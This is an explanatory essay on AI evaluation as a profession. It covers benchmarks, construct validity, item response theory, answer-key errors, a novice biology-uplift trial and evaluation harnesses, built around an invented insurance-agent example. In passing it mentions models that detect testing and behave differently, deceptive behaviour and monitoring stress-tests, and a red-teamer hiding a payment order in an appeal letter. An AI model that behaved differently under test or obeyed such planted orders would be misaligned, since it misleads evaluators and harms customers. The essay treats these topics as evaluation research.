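# Who should test AI systems: existing disciplines and the case for a profession of AI evaluation

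## What AI evaluators do and where they come from

AI evaluation is the systematic measurement of what an AI system can do, tends to do, or causes in use. Developers evaluate models before releasing them, companies evaluate them before buying them, and regulators increasingly depend on the results. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to run evaluations to identify and reduce "systemic risks". Evaluators come from software engineering, statistics, psychology, physics, auditing and the fields where the systems are used, and employers have not settled on one qualification for the work.

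The word "evaluation" is ambiguous. Burden, Tešić and colleagues (2025) note in *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* that the drafters of the AI Act used it both for measuring capabilities and for identifying risks. The term "capability evaluation" is also ambiguous. Developers and regulators use it to mean checking whether a system is safe to deploy, while a company considering adopting the system wants to know whether it can take over a particular task.

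### Terms and an example

An invented example helps to distinguish the terms. An insurer is considering using an AI agent (a language model that can use software tools and take several steps on its own) to decide appeals from customers whose claims the insurer has refused. The agent reads the policy, the claim and the appeal, then upholds or overturns the refusal. Testers give it 400 cases, ten from each of 40 policies, and their scoring rule marks 328 of its decisions (82%) correct and 72 wrong.

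Evaluation covers everything the testers do to learn how the agent decides. Once the 400 cases and the scoring rule are fixed, they form a benchmark, so the insurer can run a rival agent on the same cases and compare scores. ImageNet, a well-known benchmark for image recognition, works the same way. Red-teaming is a search for inputs or situations that make a system fail or show a dangerous ability. A red-teamer might hide an order to pay in an appeal letter and try variants until one works.

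Apollo Research, a London organisation, tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *A Starter Guide For Evals*, by Marius Hobbhahn and his co-workers, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking. Successful red-teaming shows that a behaviour exists, but estimating how often it would occur in ordinary use requires a benchmark. Red-teamers spend as much time as possible with the model, whereas benchmark builders should interact with it as little as possible, to avoid fitting the test to one model's quirks. The guide also distinguishes capability (whether a model can do something) from propensity (whether it tends to). The insurance agent, for example, may be able to recognise a valid appeal and still lean towards the insurer.

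The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system, and traces the term to accountancy. For the insurance agent, assurance would mean giving the insurer's board, regulator and customers grounds for relying on the agent, through both test results and records of how the company built the system and handles known risks.

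An audit is narrower, because an auditor examines a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. The UK government distinguishes a bias audit, which looks for unfair bias in a system's inputs and outputs, from a compliance audit, which reviews adherence to internal policies, regulations and, where relevant, the law. If the insurer's rules require a person to check every refusal above a certain sum, an auditor could sample the files and report whether staff followed the rule. The 82% figure is not an audit conclusion, because nobody has yet said what score would be good enough.

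Who does the testing also matters. An assessment is first-party if the company that built the agent runs the 400 cases itself, and second-party if the company pays a testing firm to run them. A third-party assessor has no contract with the developer. In practice, the terms are used more loosely. The UK government applies "third-party" to outside firms that sell assurance tools and services, many of which would count as second-party under the strict definition.

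METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates the most capable models, is hard to classify. It describes itself as the "canonical third party assessor" in a 2026 job advertisement, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* explains that the organisation has also started to place researchers inside AI companies to investigate incidents and stress-test the monitoring of internal agents. This work presumably requires some agreement with the company on access and confidentiality. Such access lets an assessor see far more, but it also makes the strict definition of a third party harder to meet.

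### The steps of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a claim, such as "The agent decides appeals under these 40 policies correctly at least as often as the insurer's own staff." That claim can be tested because it names a system, a range of cases and a point of comparison, whereas "The agent is good at appeals" is too vague. The right claim depends on the decision it will inform. An insurer choosing between two agents only needs to know which does better, while a regulator may care more about how bad the worst mistakes are.

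Next the evaluators choose what to measure. Burden and colleagues list six kinds of indicator: performance, fairness, safety, robustness and reliability, other behavioural features, and cost. They also distinguish an average over many cases from an extreme, such as the worst failure anyone can provoke. The 82% is an average measure of performance, so it doesn't show whether the 72 errors fall mainly on customers with valid claims, or whether they are minor or ruinous. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure.

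The evaluators then build the test. They can take cases from live operation, draw a sample that represents real use, or design their own. Live appeals are realistic, but a wrong decision harms a customer. Designed cases avoid this harm and allow finer control, but they may leave out whatever makes real appeals difficult. Someone must also decide what counts as correct. This is simple for a sum, which has one right answer, but an appeal over an ambiguous exclusion clause may need a rubric and a specialist to apply it. The evaluators also need a harness, the software that gives the model its tasks and tools, records what it does and scores the result.

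Elicitation is the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Apollo Research expects evaluators to know how to do this through careful prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), reinforcement learning, and scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and keep acting over many steps). A malicious user would probably fine-tune a model as well as prompt it, so a tester who only prompts may miss what that user would find. The amount of elicitation needed depends on the claim being tested. Testers should run the insurance agent exactly as the insurer will set it up if they want to learn how it will behave in the insurer's office, but they should put much more effort into elicitation if they want to learn what the underlying model could do for a malicious user.

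Running and scoring tests takes up much of an evaluator's working day. At METR, evaluators connect a new model to the organisation's agent software, run it on the tasks and check the results closely, which includes reading transcripts for bugs. An evaluation engineer at Apollo Research runs a campaign of tests every couple of weeks on models from the major developers. Small faults can distort the results. If the insurance agent's document reader crashes on some policies, for example, the harness may record the agent's decisions as wrong even though the agent never saw the text. When evaluators don't have time to score every output by hand, they often use a model judge, a language model that scores another model's output, and then have to check how reliable its scores are.

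The 82% score needs an estimate of its uncertainty, because another 400 cases would give a somewhat different figure. The uncertainty also depends on how the cases are grouped. Ten cases under one policy share its wording, so an agent that misreads a single clause can fail several of them. As a result, 400 cases from 40 policies usually provide less information than 400 from 400 policies.

Evaluators must also rule out other explanations for the result. Suppose the insurer's original refusal was right in 82% of the test cases. An agent that upheld every refusal without reading the case would also score 82%, so testers could check how the agent treats appeals that plainly deserve to succeed. The model's training data may also have contained the cases and their outcomes, in which case testers could rewrite the cases so that memorised outcomes don't help. A more recent worry is that models can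 detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has a team working on this problem, according to its 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

Last, the evaluators report to the people who will rely on the result. METR writes for several audiences, including regulators, the general public and readers of system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model. The main danger at this stage is overstating the result. Behavioural tests cover a small fraction of the possible inputs, as Apollo Research warns its newcomers, and should not be the only support for a high-confidence conclusion. An honest report on the insurance agent would give the score, the kind of cases it came from, the set-up and the checks that the testers did not make.

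In practice, few evaluators go through these steps once and in order. Apollo Research advises beginners to pick a quantity, look for a crude way to measure it, formalise the procedure, find its weaknesses and repeat. Evaluators also have to replace tests as models improve. METR reports that its best-known measure, which rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, is close to saturation, meaning that the tasks are nearly too easy to measure the strongest models, and it is building a successor.

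### How the research divides

Burden and three colleagues at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge made the broadest survey of this work. They collected more than 125 papers, mostly from the preceding five years, and annotated each for its goals, methods and the culture of the people behind it. They defined AI evaluation as measuring and anticipating the behaviour of AI systems and their effect on society, to inform decisions about their use. They used the annotations to identify six "paradigms", groups of studies that share aims, methods and assumptions.

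| Paradigm | Papers | Usual aim | Disciplines behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | 72 (57%) | Compare systems by their scores on standard tasks | None stands out |
| Exploratory | 18 (14%) | Test a hypothesis about why a system behaves as it does | AI, psychology, cognitive science |
| Construct-oriented | 15 (12%) | Infer an underlying ability or trait from a system's responses | Psychology, cognitive science |
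| Evals | 13 (10%) | Find unsafe behaviour and dangerous abilities | Security, biology |
| Test, evaluation, verification and validation | 10 (7.9%) | Put bounds or guarantees on behaviour | Control theory, software verification |
| Real-world impact | 4 (3.2%) | Measure effects on people who use the system | Social and clinical sciences |

A few papers belong to more than one group and count twice. "Evals" has a narrower meaning in this scheme than in everyday use in the field, where it can refer to almost any test of a model.

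The 400-case test of the insurance agent is benchmarking, and the other groups suggest what it leaves out. A construct-oriented psychologist would try to infer how well the agent handles conditional clauses, for example, and use that to predict its results on policies outside the test. A social scientist would run a trial that assigns some appeals to staff using the agent and others to staff working alone. An engineer from the verification tradition would look for conditions under which the agent's errors stay below a fixed bound.

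Each of these approaches has limitations. Burden and colleagues observe that construct-oriented work relies on theories of human psychology that may not fit a machine, that formal guarantees require an understanding of how a system works that is often lacking for general-purpose models, and that trials with human participants run more slowly than AI development. When red-teaming finds no flaws, that does not show there are none. Burden and colleagues also found that developers commonly combine benchmarks with safety evals, but that other combinations are still rare. They attribute this partly to researchers working within their own communities, using conflicting terms and overlooking each other's results.

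The shares in the table may not reflect how much evaluation work each discipline does. The authors picked papers for variety as well as influence, and they acknowledge that benchmarking may be overrepresented. They left out interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and research on how people react to AI systems, so neuroscience and parts of psychology have smaller shares than they might otherwise. They also counted papers rather than people, and a developer's internal release tests may never become a paper. Auditing has no group of its own in the scheme. The survey does establish that several disciplines already evaluate AI systems, with different ideas of what a good result looks like.

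### What employers ask for

Job advertisements show more directly who gets to evaluate frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Apollo Research describes its ideal evaluator in the starter guide, an early version of which went to participants in a hackathon in November 2023. The central skill is steering language models, which means getting them to do specific things. A scientific mindset and software engineering skills also matter. Hobbhahn and his co-workers present all of these as helpful rather than required, and they argue that evaluation needs less background knowledge than many other fields. They write that people disagree about whether a good scientist needs a doctorate, but that most people are much better scientists after completing one.

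Two years later, Apollo Research still required no formal background and welcomed self-taught candidates, according to *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer*, a job posting that closed in October 2025. But a newcomer could hardly get in without earlier work, because the organisation wanted people who had designed and run experiments and tested alternative explanations of their findings. It also wanted good writing, strong Python and "comprehensive experience" of steering models. Applicants sat a take-home test of about two and a half hours and three technical interviews based on the job's tasks.

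METR leans further towards engineering. In postings of March 2026, METR (2026) was hiring mainly for the team that runs its evaluations, and said that the team's work called for research execution and software engineering far more than for research science. In a later advertisement for the same team, METR requires software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, and lists research understanding and taste among the "nice to haves". In an earlier advertisement for researchers, METR wanted people who could critique a research proposal and work out an answer to an ill-posed question, but they only needed to code well enough to write a quick data-analysis script in Python. The difference may reflect a division of labour between people who design evaluations and people who run them, more than a change of mind. The firmest demand for experience in the March postings is for a cloud infrastructure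 engineer, who needs at least eight years in the trade. METR selects candidates on their performance in a code screen, take-home tests and typically a work trial of about two days, according to METR's *Careers*.

The UK AI Security Institute's hiring requirements differ by team. Its 2026 *Research Assistant* notice, for a junior post in the group that studies how AI systems influence people, requires a relevant bachelor's degree, with psychology and cognitive science among the preferred fields. It also requires experience of running experiments on human subjects, strong coding and a strong knowledge of advanced statistics such as multilevel regression (a method for data that fall into groups, as the insurance cases do). The model transparency team, which studies whether tests of advanced models can still be trusted, requires no degree and accepts blog posts as part of a track record. It hires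 research scientists, who must be able to find flaws in safety claims, and research engineers, who must write production-quality code. Another role, in late 2025, called for statistical inference and three years in a quantitative research discipline. The chemistry and biology team's *Expression of Interest* asks for a technical, scientific or research background, which can be in machine learning.

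The route into AI evaluation can be indirect. Cozmin Ududec, the Institute's head of science of evaluation, took a doctorate in physics, on the foundations of quantum theory, and was then chief scientist at a start-up that worked on electricity grids. He recounts this in *Cozmin Ududec (Coz)*, a profile published by MATS, a training programme in AI safety research.

All three employers want people who can write code and work directly with language models. But the AI Security Institute's team on human influence also looks for skill in experimental method and statistics, Apollo Research for people who doubt their own results, and METR's execution team for engineering skill and speed. None of them asks for a professional certificate in evaluation. METR offers its technical staff $285,548 to $503,116, Apollo offers £100,000 to £200,000, and most offers at the Institute fall between £65,000 and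 £145,000. The Institute, which is part of the government, therefore has to recruit from the same small pool with less money.

### Which training should lead

In 2024 some evaluators who thought the field's methods were not good enough began to call for a "science of evals". They compared the field to early aviation, when pioneers were still trying to get aircraft to fly reliably, and pointed out that a trivial change in the format of a prompt could shift a model's score. A mature field, they said, would have agreed procedures and statistical confidence estimates, and everyone would know in advance what follows from a given result. Critics answered that this standard was too demanding. They said that one convincing demonstration of a dangerous ability can lead a government to act, and that engineers keep aircraft safe partly by limiting the conditions in which they fly. Supporters replied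 that officials and companies will read "we ran the tests and found nothing" as evidence of safety whether or not the testers intended it, so the tests must be reliable enough to support that conclusion.

People disagree about which training should lead the work, and whether any existing one is enough. Those who favour engineers argue that most evaluations still succeed or fail on how well they are carried out. Apollo Research argues that many open questions are conceptually simple and that progress comes from people who get experiments done quickly, though it expects evaluators to specialise as the field matures. The opposing argument is that an engineer can run all 400 insurance appeals without a fault and still score them by a rule that no insurance lawyer would accept, or read more into 82% than the sample allows. Psychologists, statisticians and auditors have each spent decades on one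 of these problems, but a psychologist may not know how to get a model to perform at its best, and an auditor may be unable to check the harness. Some conclude that combining these skills requires a new profession, while others would rather build mixed teams from the existing disciplines. The choice depends largely on whether the most serious mistakes arise in running the test or in interpreting it. Hiring criteria can't settle that question, because they reflect what employers need this year and whom they can find.

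## Deciding what to measure: psychometrics, social science and subject experts

The insurer wants an agent that decides appeals well, but nobody can observe "deciding well" directly. Testers have to choose something they can observe, such as agreement with an adjuster's ruling on 400 files, and treat it as a sign of that quality. Social scientists have long had the same difficulty with intelligence, ideology and democracy, and psychometrics, the science of psychological and educational testing, developed to deal with it. *Conclusion*, the closing chapter of Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement, calls evaluation "a measurement problem, not merely an engineering one", because anyone who scores a model is making a claim about a property that the score can only indicate.

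### From a broad idea to a score

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), most of them at Microsoft Research, argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is "a social science measurement challenge". They adapt a four-level framework from the political scientists Adcock and Collier: a background concept, a systematized concept, measurement instruments and the measurements themselves.

The background concept is everything people mean by a term. An insurer may think a good appeal decision is one that would survive in court. A customer may want clear reasons and a quick answer, and a regulator may want similar cases to get similar treatment. To systematize the concept, somebody has to choose among these meanings and write an explicit definition. One example is "A good decision reaches the outcome that the policy wording requires, cites the clause it relies on, and doesn't depend on the customer's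 postcode."

The definition must also connect to things testers can observe, through variables that Wallach and colleagues call indicators. Here the indicators could be whether the outcome matches the policy, whether the cited clause applies, and whether the decision changes when only the postcode changes. Someone then has to decide how to combine the indicators, for instance whether a correct outcome with the wrong clause earns half a mark or none.

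The instruments are the materials and procedures that turn the definition into numbers: the instructions to the adjusters who label the files, the scoring code, and the rule that adds up the results. Testers apply them to a sample of appeals and get measurements, such as 328 correct decisions out of 400. The scoring rule here checks only the outcome, so the 82% score doesn't cover two of the three parts of the definition. The choice of sample is not one of the four levels, but it determines how far the result generalises. If none of the 40 policies covers travel, the score is weak evidence of how well the system handles travel claims.

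Separating the levels helps people see what they disagree about. If a consumer group complains that the definition ignores delay, the dispute is about the concept, and more careful scoring won't resolve it. A complaint that the scoring code mishandles partial payments means the instrument needs repair, though the concept may be fine. People who can't read code can join a dispute about the concept. Wallach and colleagues' running example is a test for text that demeans social groups. People with disabilities might point out that its definition omits being called "inspirational", a pattern they know well.

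Wallach and colleagues argue that machine-learning researchers often go directly from the background concept to the instrument. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, have only high-level definitions of a stereotype, so the crowdworkers who helped build them had to rely on their own ideas and could disagree about whether a true generalisation counts. Similarly, one mathematics benchmark's developers define mathematical reasoning in terms of problem-solving, while another's developers have contributions to research in mind, so a model's scores on the two may not measure the same skill.

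Some practitioners told Wallach and colleagues that current evaluations "kind of work" and that everyone uses them. Wallach and colleagues reply that this is no longer enough once people deploy the systems widely, and that researchers who already think about their assumptions will lose little by writing them down. The second point seems right, at least for high-stakes uses. However, their paper argues for the framework without experimental evidence that evaluators who follow it make better predictions than those who don't.

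### Kinds of validity

A test is valid to the extent that its scores support the conclusion someone draws from them. The same 400 cases could be good enough to choose between two agents but useless for deciding whether to close the appeals department. Wallach and colleagues therefore want evaluators to check validity again whenever they use a test in a new context.

Content validity is how well a test covers what it is supposed to measure. If a third of the insurer's real appeals depend on medical evidence but only 20 of the 400 test cases do, content validity is poor, however carefully the testers score each case. A claims manager could probably spot the gap by reading the test cases.

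Criterion validity is the degree to which scores track an outcome outside the test that people already care about. The insurer could collect past appeals that an independent ombudsman later decided, run several agents on them, and see whether the agents with higher test scores also match the ombudsman more often. When the outcome comes after the test, psychologists call this predictive validity. The criterion can also be flawed. An ombudsman sees only customers persistent enough to complain twice, and their cases may differ from the rest.

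A test has construct validity if its score reflects the property it is meant to measure, rather than something that merely accompanies that property. Suppose a test is meant to measure how well an agent applies policy wording to facts. Customers with strong cases may be more likely to get help writing their letters, so an agent could score well by favouring well-written letters. To check for this, testers could rewrite the letters clumsily while keeping the facts the same, which should not change the decisions. If they then alter one fact so that an exclusion applies, the decision should flip.

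Psychologists also check that a test's scores correlate with scores from other sound tests of the same property (convergent validity) and much less with scores from tests of different properties (discriminant validity). If scores on the appeals test correlated more strongly with scores on an essay-writing test than with scores on a test of insurance law, the insurer would have reason to doubt the test. Many researchers now treat construct validity as the overall question, with content and criterion validity as part of the evidence.

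Wallach and colleagues add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of measuring. If the insurer's own adjusters write the answer key and the insurer pays the agent's developer by the score, the developer has an incentive to make the agent copy the adjusters' habits, including any tendency to refuse claims too readily.

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark developers attend to these matters. They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out the clearly irrelevant ones. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read the remaining 522 and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark for language models or substantially changed an old one.

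The reviewers found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Together, these figures imply that only about two benchmarks in five had a stated, widely agreed definition. Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, 12.3% drew their items only from datasets that were easy to get, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

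These counts cover peer-reviewed benchmarks up to 2024. They exclude tests that AI companies released without formal peer review, which may be better or worse. A benchmark can also do poorly on the checklist and still be useful. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, generally valid for measuring grade-school mathematics. They object to treating the result as a measure of "logical reasoning", since the problems also test reading and arithmetic. Models also do noticeably worse on new questions of the same type, which suggests that some were trained on the originals.

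### What item response theory adds to a percentage

A percentage treats every case as equally informative. Item response theory, which psychometricians developed for human exams, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each question together. In its two-parameter form, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the agent's ability, and b is the case's difficulty on the same scale. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the case separates stronger agents from weaker ones, and exp is the exponential function. If ability equals difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success. If a = 1 and ability exceeds difficulty by one unit, then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability of success is 1/1.37, or 73%. The probabilities for other values are as follows.

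| Ability minus difficulty (θ − b) | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 38% | 27% | 12% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 73% | 88% |
| 2 | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A case with a discrimination of a = 0.5 hardly distinguishes a good agent from a mediocre one, but a case with a = 2 separates them well if its difficulty is close to their ability. One item in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) has a discrimination of about 2.45. A model whose ability is half a unit below that item's difficulty would answer it correctly 23% of the time, and a model half a unit above would do so 77% of the time.

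Under this theory, a plain percentage is good enough if every case has the same discrimination (the Rasch model), because the number of correct answers then contains all the information about ability. Two agents that both score 82% on the same cases get the same θ. If discrimination varies, the one of the two that got more of the sharply discriminating cases right gets a higher estimate. Once testers know how difficult the cases are, they can also compare agents that were tested on different sets of cases, which raw percentages don't allow.

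Stanford AIMS Lab reports work in which 50 questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, led to decisions as accurate as those based on thousands of fixed questions. It also reports that researchers who flagged items with odd statistics found real faults, such as wrong answer keys, in up to 84% of them. On the appeals test, a case that the best agents fail and the worst agents pass would be worth sending back to an adjuster.

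The main obstacle for AI is the small number of test-takers. The two-parameter model has one ability for each agent plus a difficulty and a discrimination for each case. With two agents and 400 cases, the insurer would have 800 right-or-wrong results to estimate 802 quantities. Analysts can still produce estimates by assuming in advance which values are likely, but the estimates then depend heavily on those assumptions. A school exam board can calibrate its questions on many thousands of pupils. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes calibration from tens or hundreds of models, which can be much less precise. Running one model many times reduces the noise in its answers but doesn't add test-takers. Many models also share a base model or much of their training text, so a hundred models may provide much less independent evidence than a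 hundred people.

The theory also assumes that, once we know an agent's ability, its results on different cases are independent. The appeals test violates this assumption even for an agent that keeps no memory between cases, because the ten cases under each policy share that policy's wording. A single ability may also not be enough to describe an agent. *Diagnosing Model--Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) starts from the observation that different items systematically favour different models, and adds a term for how well each model suits each item. For the insurer, one agent might be stronger on medical appeals and another on storm damage, and a single θ for each agent would not show the difference.

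Another difficulty is that many test items were written for humans. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American school mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score doesn't predict how well it will handle large numbers, which are hard for language models. Calibrations can also go out of date. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) used only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and acknowledges that its estimates may not hold for larger frontier models.

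Stanford AIMS Lab is more optimistic and reports that these statistical models fit AI benchmark data well, since right and wrong answers form the same kind of table whether people or AI systems give them. This is a fair defence of the statistics, but a good fit doesn't show what θ represents. The lab itself calls validity "the hard part", because no purely statistical procedure can establish it.

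### Subject experts and the answer key

Subject experts supply much of the knowledge that statistics can't. An experienced insurance adjuster may know that a regulator's rule overrides an exclusion clause in a policy that never mentions the rule. An engineer who wrote the answer key from the policy text alone would mark the agent wrong for correctly applying that rule. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, concludes that human experts "remain essential" for labelling data, grading answers and validating results where automated methods fall short. It also recommends checking synthetic test cases with experts and against real user logs.

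Experts disagree, however, and the answer key inherits their disagreements. Suppose two adjusters decide the 400 appeals separately, each upholds half the refusals and overturns half, and they agree on 85% of cases. Some of this agreement would occur by chance. Two people who each tossed a coin would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

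κ = (0.85 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.70

Kappa depends on how often the adjusters give each answer. If both upheld 82% of refusals, they would agree by chance on about 70% of cases, and the same 85% agreement would give a kappa of only 0.49. An insurer that hears "our experts agree 85% of the time" should also ask how evenly the experts' answers were split.

The disagreement changes how to interpret the agent's 82%. If one adjuster's rulings were the key, the other adjuster would score 85%, so the agent is only three points behind a human professional. Suppose each appeal has a right answer and the adjusters make mistakes independently and equally often. Each adjuster would then be right about 92% of the time, a perfect agent would score 92% against either of them, and an agent that scores 82% would be right in about 88% of cases (if its mistakes are independent of theirs). But if the adjusters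 share a bias, they can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong, and kappa won't detect this. It helps to have the adjusters discuss the 60 disputed cases and to report separately on any that remain unresolved.

The same caution applies to Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks. When two of its reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.524 on a related version of kappa. The review's percentages are useful as rough estimates, but small differences between them probably mean little.

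Even in mathematics, where answers seem clear-cut, experts can produce a faulty answer key. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard, unpublished problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark, more than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and other experts had reviewed every problem. Second reviews of a random subsample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

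That estimate was far too low for the later benchmark. In a May 2026 notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. It changed a similar share of the hardest tier, 19 of 50 problems.

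The 42% figure counts every error that the update addressed, so it isn't the share of answers that were wrong. But even if only a third of the problems were too flawed as written to be answered correctly, a perfect mathematician could have scored at most about 67%. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's posts, reports that the correction raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar. The errors therefore did less to mislead people comparing models than people judging how close models were to solving every problem.

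The episode weakens the case for relying on the reputation of the experts who write a test. It doesn't show that experts are dispensable, since Epoch had people check what the AI flagged before changing the scores. A sensible insurer would budget for checking the answer key a second and third time, and would check most carefully where strong agents agree on an answer that differs from the key.

### Testing with users and affected people

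A benchmark can have all its answers right and still predict little about what happens when people use the system. Frontier models outperform experts on several benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, and many people worry that they could help a novice make a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that ability carries over to real laboratory work.

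The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. The 77 people in one group could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The 76 in the other group could use the internet but no language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

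The main outcome, fixed in advance, was whether participants completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted about 27% and 12%.

With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and Hong and colleagues calculate that they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. On some other measures, people with models did better. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of those without, though the difference could be due to chance. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4 times for a typical task, with a plausible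 range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further through the steps of most procedures.

The trial used models from mid-2025, so it doesn't show how much 2026 models would help. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it as an estimate of the worst case, since both the models and people's skill in using them will improve. The trial does show that a high benchmark score is weak evidence of a large effect in a laboratory. Experts write benchmark questions in expert language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice a wrong answer. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to watch than to read about.

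Language models helped novices much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which multiplied their odds of a correct answer by 4.16. The two experiments used different tasks, so physical skill may not explain the whole gap. Still, a regulator who saw only the computer-based result would probably expect the models to help far more in a laboratory than Hong and colleagues found.

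The insurance agent needs a field test for the same reason. Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access a system the way its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, and to include the varied ways people phrase requests. The insurer should also watch what staff do with the agent's recommendations. If they accept every refusal and challenge every payment, the combined decisions could be worse than the agent's own 82%. Customers know things that staff and engineers can't see, such as whether they understood the refusal letter or gave up because of it. Testers could interview people who never appealed, none of whom are in the 400 cases.

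Random assignment is the best way to measure such effects, but a company may be unwilling to treat customers differently at random. Chowdhury, in *The Practice of AI Testing and Evaluation*, recommends the quasi-experimental methods that social scientists use when they can't randomise. An insurer that introduces the agent in some offices before others could use one of these, difference-in-differences. Suppose the ombudsman's reversal rate falls from 12% to 8% in the offices with the agent, and from 12% to 10% in the rest. The method attributes two points of the four-point fall to the agent, because the rate fell by two points in the offices without it. This estimate is right only if the rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the agent, which the insurer can partly check by comparing their trends in earlier years. Chowdhury argues for these methods but doesn't report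 a trial of them on an AI system, though they have a long record in the study of public policy.

### The claim to lead

Psychometricians, social scientists and subject experts have a strong claim to lead in choosing what to measure, and every later step depends on that choice. Bean and colleagues' counts suggest that benchmark developers often neglect it, and the biology trial shows how wrong an informed forecast can be when nobody has tested the link between an ability and its effect.

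Their claim to lead the whole evaluation is weaker, because many of them can't build or run a test of an AI agent. The evidence for this is indirect, but it comes from their own side. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that measurement instruments can be hard for anyone outside machine learning to engage with, and warn against simply giving AI systems competency tests designed for people. The Stanford textbook leaves out large-scale systems engineering and lists agents as an open problem. Its methods suit a system that gives one response to one prompt, but the insurance agent opens a policy, searches a claims database, asks for a missing doctor's letter and recalculates a sum. It isn't obvious which of these steps is the "item", or whether a failed database search should count against the agent's ability, and someone has to read the logs and understand the harness to decide.

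Engineers can also learn to define a concept, just as some psychologists learn to code. The 29 reviewers who examined construct validity for Bean and colleagues were experts in machine learning and language processing. Wallach and colleagues concede that an evaluator can use their framework without talking to a social scientist, though they think it unwise when the stakes are high. But an engineer is unlikely to learn from a checklist what an adjuster knows about insurance law or what a refused customer has experienced.

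It would make sense for the people who define the target to have the final say on the definition and on what the final report may claim, and for engineers to run the test. The two groups need to work at the same time, because cost and feasibility often force changes to the definition. If the engineers find that the agent's logs don't record which clause it relied on, the people who wrote the definition must either get the insurer to pay for better logs or stop claiming that the test measures how the agent applies clauses.

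## Building and running the test: software engineering

The insurer now has a definition of a good decision, 400 appeals and an answer key. It still needs software that gives the appeals to the agent, lets the agent search the claims database, and records and scores what it does. Software engineers do most of this work, and a fault in their code can change the 82% result as easily as a fault in the agent.

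### What a harness does

One example of a harness is *Inspect*, an open-source framework that the UK AI Security Institute develops with Meridian Labs. It comes with more than 200 ready-made evaluations, and evaluators can write their own in a short Python file that defines a task as a dataset, a solver and a scorer.

The dataset is usually a table with an input and a target in each row. For the insurance agent, the input would be the appeal with the policy and claim files, and the target would be "uphold" or "overturn". A row can also hold extra information, such as the policy number, which the analysts will need to group the cases.

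The solver produces an answer for each row. In the simplest evaluations, it sends the input to the model once and collects the reply. An agent needs a loop, in which the model receives the appeal and calls a tool, such as a search of the claims database, and the harness runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. This repeats until the model submits a decision. Testers can cap the number of messages, the time or the cost so that a stuck agent doesn't run indefinitely.

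These settings can change the score. One of Inspect's examples, a hacking exercise, allows the agent up to three attempts. That may be reasonable for a puzzle with a hidden password, but an appeal has only two possible outcomes, so an agent that could retry after a wrong answer would need at most two attempts per appeal to score 100%.

The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs. The harness can copy the same files into a new sandbox for each case, so nothing the agent does in one appeal affects the next.

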